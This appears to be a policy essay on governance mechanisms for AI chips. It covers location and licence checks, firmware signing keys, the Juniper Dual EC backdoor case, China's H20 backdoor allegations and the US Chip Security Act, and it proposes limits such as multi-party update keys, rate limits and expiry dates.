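With p = 23, Q = 5 and d = 3, P is 10. If s is 4, the output is the remainder when 5⁴ = 625 is divided by 23, which is 4. The next s is the remainder when 10⁴ is divided by 23, which is 18. An eavesdropper who sees the output 4 and knows d can calculate 4³ = 64, which also leaves a remainder of 18. The real generator uses elliptic curves and drops part of each output, so the eavesdropper has to guess the missing part, but the attack works the same way.

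In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers warned that whoever had chosen the standard's constants might know d. Juniper used its own Q, which should have dealt with that worry, but in 2012 somebody replaced it in the company's source code with a different Q. Juniper's firewalls sent some of the generator's output unencrypted when they set up a connection, so anyone who knew the matching d could work out the keys and read the traffic.

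Juniper found the change in December 2015, together with another that let anyone with a certain password log in as an administrator. It released corrected software and later removed the generator.

Juniper's software used a design that could contain a backdoor, and an intruder needed to change only one number to take it over. Juniper then delivered the altered software to customers for about three years. Checking Juniper's signature would not have protected them, because Juniper had approved the software. On an AI chip, the corresponding target would be the public keys in the firmware that determine whose licences and updates the chip accepts.

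### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The United States had restricted sales of the chip in April and had just promised to allow them again.

TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) gives most of the regulator's statement. The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It summoned NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor security risks" and supply documents.

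The statement named no expert, flaw or test. It also left unclear whether the H20 already contained these functions or whether engineers could add them. Published sources supported the weaker claim, that engineers could add them. Petrie had argued in 2024 that vendors could add a licence check to some existing chips with a firmware update. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, he also says that NVIDIA's documents show its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. That key could support tracking, but it does not track anything by itself.

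NVIDIA replied that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control (Qian 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). Days later, in a longer statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA said that its chips do not and should not have such functions. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

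That statement offered no technical evidence either. It is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied the regulator, since even inspectors who take chips apart can miss a hidden circuit.

NVIDIA also distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user". It has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some overseas providers, though the software still can't switch off a chip.

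Beijing acted on its suspicions without publishing any proof. By mid-August 2025, officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). DW (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that China effectively barred H20 sales from that month. In early 2026, the government reportedly told some technology companies that it would approve purchases of the much faster H200 only in special cases, such as research with universities. One analyst told Reuters that Beijing hoped for larger American concessions on technology controls.

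By August 2026, China was letting in limited numbers of NVIDIA H200s for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) also found public tenders in which Chinese military-linked buyers asked for NVIDIA chips or ones with matching specifications, although the records don't show what the suppliers delivered.

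Beijing's approval of H200 purchases would be odd if the regulator had found a backdoor in the H20, because the two chips belong to the same generation and a hardware backdoor would probably be in both. General distrust of American chips, or bargaining over export rules, fits the events better. Still, a government can let a chatbot company use a suspect chip while banning it from a ministry, so the approvals don't prove that Beijing dropped its concerns.

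By late 2026, Chinese officials were criticising the US export restrictions themselves. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced chips remotely, which also requires licences for shipments to companies in Malaysia and four other countries. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that he repeated this position on 23 November, when a journalist asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy American chips. He did not mention backdoors in the reported remarks.

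By then NVIDIA had stopped shipping its Hopper data-centre chips to China, which also made the question less urgent. Sixteen months after the summons, neither the regulator nor anyone else appears to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

### Does the Clipper comparison hold?

NVIDIA and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip as a warning against governance functions. The Action Fund answers that a location check needs no new hardware, can't read any data, and would be a public process run by companies instead of a secret government programme.

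By far the strongest objection to comparing location checks on AI chips with the Clipper chip concerns data. Clipper was dangerous because a thief with both halves of a chip's key could decrypt calls from that phone, including recordings of old ones. Stealing an AI chip's location key would let a thief fake the chip's location but not decrypt a model, since that key never encrypted it. The comparison therefore fails on this point if the location reply has its own key and sends only a signature.

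The Action Fund's point about hardware is weak, because the change in Juniper's firewalls was also only in software. Software is easier to repair than a circuit, but it is also easier to alter. Company control may reassure an American customer who worries about government surveillance, but it won't reassure a Chinese regulator, because an American company has to obey American law.

The Juniper case is the better precedent for the critics. They can accept that a location check has no decryption key and still object that attackers could target its signing keys, update channel and extra code. A flaw would affect every chip with the same firmware, including those in friendly countries. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use such a flaw to locate chips in sensitive government and military systems. It also fears that older chips would keep their flaws after the rules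 changed.

Something similar has already happened with ordinary monitoring software. The security firm Lava identified the 32 B300 chips at apparently Chinese addresses through NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a tool that operators use to monitor their servers' health. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that people outside the data centre can often reach this tool, sometimes without a password. This weakness helped to expose apparent smuggling, but a foreign intelligence service could also use it to count the chips in an American laboratory.

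Designers have three main replies to these objections. One is to give the function no write access, so a request can't change any setting or start any program. The operator can reinforce this with a relay that discards every message that isn't exactly 32 bytes long. The 500-byte attack would then fail even if the firmware contained the mistake.

The designers would also keep the location check separate from the data path. The Action Fund says the check would run independently of the chip's work, much as temperature monitoring does. That separation would be harder on current NVIDIA chips than the comparison suggests, because the firmware that would run the check also handles the keys that protect tenants' data. An attacker who took over the check's signing code might be able to reach those keys, unless the designers put the check on its own small processor or in isolated memory.

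The remaining safeguard is to disclose the specification and source code, but this helps only if somebody acts on what reviewers find. For example, the warning about Dual EC had been public for five years when somebody altered Juniper's version of it.

Much of this risk exists already. NVIDIA's chips hold signing keys and accept signed firmware today, and a thief with the company's firmware key could do far more damage than one who took over a location check. The check adds its own code, the servers that send the requests, and the records those servers keep. If it added 2,000 lines to firmware that has 500,000, the code would grow by only 0.4%, but the risk could grow by a larger percentage because the new lines handle messages from outside the building.

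Updates create a harder problem, because the channel that repairs a flaw can also change what the function does. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the function so simple that it rarely needs changing. That is realistic for a location reply, but a rule engine meant to follow policy will keep needing updates as the policy changes.

The functions also differ in how much harm a failure would do, since a broken licence check stops the chips, while a broken location check only deprives the verifier of some evidence. NVIDIA points out that hospitals use its processors in CT scanners and that air-traffic systems use them to track aircraft, and the Center warns of deaths if such systems shut down without a backup. A rule limited to data-centre AI chips would spare most scanners, but it would still affect a hospital that rents data-centre chips to run its software. For this reason, I find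 the critics convincing on licence checks, but much less so on location checks.

The remaining argument against location replies is that a tracking requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive functions on the chip, a concern Export Compliance Daily attributes to some policy experts. The current bill, the Chip Security Act, would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, already plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before connecting.

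A customer who accepts a location check therefore needs to consider that the same update channel could probably deliver a licence check later, if the chip has the security features that Petrie's firmware design requires.

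## Limiting what the holders of the mechanism may do

Strong keys and careful inspection protect a chip's owner against thieves and forgers, but they offer little protection against an official or vendor who decides to use the mechanism for another purpose. For example, a company or agency that lawfully holds the signing key could send an update that turns a location check into a licence check, and the update would carry a genuine signature.

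### What a lawful key holder could do

The easiest way to abuse the mechanism is to query the chips more often than intended, which requires no update. An official who is supposed to check the 2,400 chips in Malaysia once a month could send each of them a request every minute. Each reply would look the same as before, but each chip would send 525,600 a year instead of 12. Gaps in the replies would show when the operator restarted a server or prepared it for a new tenant, so the official could use the location check as a crude usage monitor.

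A firmware update could let the official learn much more. The firmware that signs location replies could start including the chip's utilisation in them, and an owner who doesn't compare firmware versions might not notice for months.

A licence issuer that wants to punish an operator can delay renewing its licences and blame a backlog. Suppose the operator requests renewal of its 30-day licences 15 days before they expire, and the issuer takes three weeks to answer. The chips would stand idle for six days. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost an operator with 2,300 chips about $1 million.

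The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the US administration cleared sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A government could also trade permission to run chips. A foreign customer whose data centre will stop next month without that permission is in a much weaker bargaining position than one waiting for a delivery.

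Key holders can also favour a customer by ignoring a failed check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times account of a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer. Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, and it then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. If only one agency receives the results of location checks, nobody else can tell whether it has overlooked a failure. The agency could send a congressional committee the number of failures each month, which would reveal almost nothing about individual customers.

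### Limits built into the chip

The chip itself can limit how often it answers, so that a verifier cannot check its location every minute. If one location check takes 50 challenges, the chip could answer at most 100 a month, enough for one check and one retry. The verifier would have to sign a request to start each check. Otherwise, an outsider could use up the allowance and leave a compliant owner unable to prove where the chip is.

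If this limit is in the firmware, an update can remove it. Designers can make it permanent by building the function into the chip's circuits, since a circuit that can return only a signature can't start reporting utilisation. But any flaw in the circuit would also be permanent, and the circuit can't be added to chips already in use. A sensible compromise is to fix the format and number of replies in hardware and leave the surrounding code in firmware, where it can be repaired.

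Where updates remain possible, several parties can share control over them. Suppose the chip stores five public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite and installs an update only if it carries signatures from three of the five key holders. Each holder checks that the update matches its published source and then decides whether to sign. Any three holders can act, and any three can block, because the remaining two are too few to approve anything. In general, if an update needs k signatures out of n, it takes k holders to act and

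n − k + 1

holders to block.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure in a given year. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least three of the five give in is about 0.9%. But they may not be independent. If an American vendor, an American agency and an American auditor each hold a key, the US government could obtain the three signatures needed for an update. Organizations in any one country should therefore hold no more than two keys, so that its government can neither push through an update nor block one without help.

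Rivals under a treaty would want stronger protection. If the United States and China held two keys each and a neutral body held the fifth, China and the neutral body could change the rules on American chips over American objections. Requiring four signatures would give each side a veto, but either side could also use it to block the repair of a flaw that its own spies were using.

The number of required signatures also has to be fixed in hardware. Otherwise, three compliant holders could use one update to make a single key enough for all later decisions.

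If chips accept only firmware listed in the public log described earlier, even an update made under a secret order leaves a public entry. A mandatory 30-day wait after publication would give owners time to object. Urgent repairs would need an exception, but people might then label a new function an urgent repair to avoid the wait. Requiring all five signatures for urgent updates would make this harder, though one unavailable holder could then delay a real repair.

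The owner's approval could be another condition, but it means little if an owner that refuses loses its security patches or its next delivery. NVIDIA's partner rule for Southeast Asia already puts cloud companies in a similar position. Vendors should therefore ship security patches separately from new rules, so that an owner can refuse the rules and still get the patches.

An export official can't let a suspected smuggler opt out of a location check, so for export controls it makes more sense to ask for consent when the chip is sold. The buyer would agree to a precisely described function, and the vendor would need a new agreement to add anything to it.

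An expiry date limits how long the holders of a mechanism can use it. For example, a chip could stop responding to location requests after five years unless its owner agrees to an extension. Since the operator might tamper with a clock, the chip could count 43,800 hours of running time instead. When a licence check expires, the chip must be free to run without a licence, because otherwise the expiry date would disable the chip.

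### From the chip's owner to a quorum of states

Someone also has to set the rules. Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design, a sealed guarantee processor, allows a range of parties to do this, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

An owner might set a rule for its own chips to convince others that it will keep a promise, such as not to train models above a certain size. This gives nobody else power over the chips, but the owner could drop the rule once it became inconvenient. Others would have little reason to trust the promise unless the owner locked the rule for a fixed period.

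If a quorum of states must approve rule changes, no single owner or government can drop a rule. But the states with keys could agree on rules that suit their own companies, and a country without a key would have no say. Malaysia could be in that position even though it hosts thousands of the chips.

The hardware can restrict the quorum too. The design could let states change only certain values, such as the ceiling on a training run, and prevent them from adding measurements. They could then lower the ceiling from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ but not start reading users' prompts. They also couldn't respond if developers found a way to train that the existing meter didn't count. For a first treaty, that risk seems acceptable, because states are unlikely to sign if they can't tell what the mechanism might do in five years.

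### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The main US attempt to write such limits into law is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

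The requirements became looser over that period, from Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) to Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the March version. In the table, "optional" means that the Secretary of Commerce decides.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the first mechanisms | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable | The same, as far as the Secretary's own recommendations support it |
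| Deadline for them | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms that the Secretary finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |

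The May 2025 bill required location verification for every chip it covered. Under the June 2026 version, the Secretary could accept any of these:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic confirmation that all chips are accounted for, from an American-based company that keeps continuous control of them or another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
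- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An audit reveals much more about a customer than a ping does, and the Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies. That makes sense if the risk of smuggling varies, but it would also let an official impose the most intrusive method on a customer for political reasons. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic" but doesn't say that they must be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

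The 2025 bill would have made it easy to expand the mechanism. It would have required the Secretary to study "workload verification methods" and ways to modify chips that someone had acquired illegally. It would also have allowed later mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. The June 2026 version drops these provisions, but it would still require the Secretary to study any other method that might prevent "unauthorized use", and would allow stronger mechanisms afterwards. The Secretary would have to "prioritize" reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing them, which is a weaker requirement than a limit.

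The clause on kill switches first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025). Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the act may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip works). The act therefore doesn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary to require one under another law either. A ban would say that the Secretary "may not" require one. The same list of clauses also leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers untouched.

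The same list covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so vendors probably wouldn't have to redesign their chips. They would likely add a check in firmware, which is cheaper and faster to introduce but also easier to widen later.

Both versions of Huizenga's bill let the Secretary record the location and current user of every covered chip. Under the 2025 version, the Secretary could require only licence holders to supply the information. The June 2026 version extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. Neither version sets a limit on how long the department may keep the record or restricts its use to smuggling cases.

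The June version applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally keep licensing information from the public unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Those rules protect the record from competitors much better than from other parts of the government.

Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. That use may be worthwhile, but it also shows how quickly people find new purposes for a record, even before anyone has started to keep it. A deletion deadline would reduce the temptation to find more. If the department kept monthly results for a million chips for five years, it would have 60 million entries. A 90-day limit would cut that to about 3 million, and the department would still know where each chip was last month.

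### The defence bill in early December 2026

Huizenga and his allies have tried to pass the act as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In August 2025 he drafted an amendment to the previous year's defence bill, but it did not succeed. This time the Senate's version includes the act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

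Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the chip provisions in November, and that the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions. The Korea Times reported that the administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by mid-November.

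On 3 December the outcome was still open. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. He put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. Measures included in one chamber's version may not become law. A year earlier, another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, was left out of the final defence bill after NVIDIA's chief executive met the president, according to The Business Times.

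If the June version became law at the end of December 2026, the Secretary would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and require the first mechanisms by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030.

### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that location mandates are feasible. Congressman Bill Foster says NVIDIA staff privately told him they are, but Foster, a Democrat, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act and has an interest in showing that it would work.

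Even so, his account is plausible. Engineers have made a basic timing check work on the H100, and NVIDIA now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of their chips. But nobody has publicly shown that such checks work reliably on a million chips, with so few false failures that officials could investigate them.

The industry's objection was strongest against the 2025 bill, which gave companies 180 days to equip every exported chip with location verification. It is much weaker against the June 2026 version, which gives them a year, accepts audits instead of pings and requires only techniques that are already feasible. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

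At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive said it was "difficult," if not "impossible," to tell exactly where the company's chips end up, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). He was describing a supply chain in which NVIDIA doesn't always know its customers' customers. That is a reason to doubt paperwork about where chips go, and if anything it strengthens the case for checking their location through the chips themselves.

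### The licensing bill planned for 2027

The stricter law that Foster plans for 2027 would require a licence check on every advanced processor, which would change the balance of power between the government and the chip's owner. Under the Chip Security Act, an official who distrusts a customer has to act on the evidence, perhaps by refusing future exports. With a licence check, the official could decline to renew the customer's licence instead.

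Congress can override the clause on kill switches with a new law, so the clause would not block Foster's plan. His party will control both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. He would still need Republican support to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

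A licensing law would require much stronger safeguards than a location law. It should make renewal automatic unless the issuer gives a written reason, and let the customer appeal. The issuer could also deposit an extra month of licences with a court or a neutral body, which would release them during an appeal. A guilty customer would gain up to 30 days of computing, but that seems acceptable if it avoids shutting down an innocent one by mistake.

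### Which limits would last

A new government can easily remove limits that depend on the previous one's goodwill. The executive order of October 2023 on AI reporting lasted about 15 months. The Business Times argues that putting chip controls into law would stop a future president from trading them away. This is true of the parts of the Chip Security Act that use "shall", but where the Act uses "may", each new Secretary could choose differently without asking Congress.

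A court could order an American vendor to hand over records or help with an investigation, but it could also protect a chip's owner by stopping an official who had exceeded the law.

| Limit | After a change of government | Against a court order to an American vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's promise not to add a kill switch | Weak if the new government puts pressure on the vendor | Weak |
| An executive order or agency policy | Weak | Weak |
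| The act's current clause on kill switches | Stays in force, but forbids nothing | Weak |
| A law that says officials "may not" | Strong until Congress repeals it | Strong, because courts have to apply it |
| Prompt deletion of records | Protects old records, not future ones | Strong for anything already deleted |
| Three of five keys, with no more than two in one country | Strong | Strong, unless key holders abroad agree to help |
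| A function fixed in hardware | Strong for chips already sold | Strong for chips already sold |

Courts would protect a foreign customer less than they protect most people who deal with the US government. The June 2026 version applies a section of the 2018 act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal provisions on judicial review. A Malaysian operator could still bring a constitutional claim, but would struggle to get a judge to examine whether an official had treated it fairly. It also has no vote in American elections. The most valuable limits for such a customer are the ones it can check before buying the chip: a fixed list of replies, keys in several countries and a date on which the function ends.
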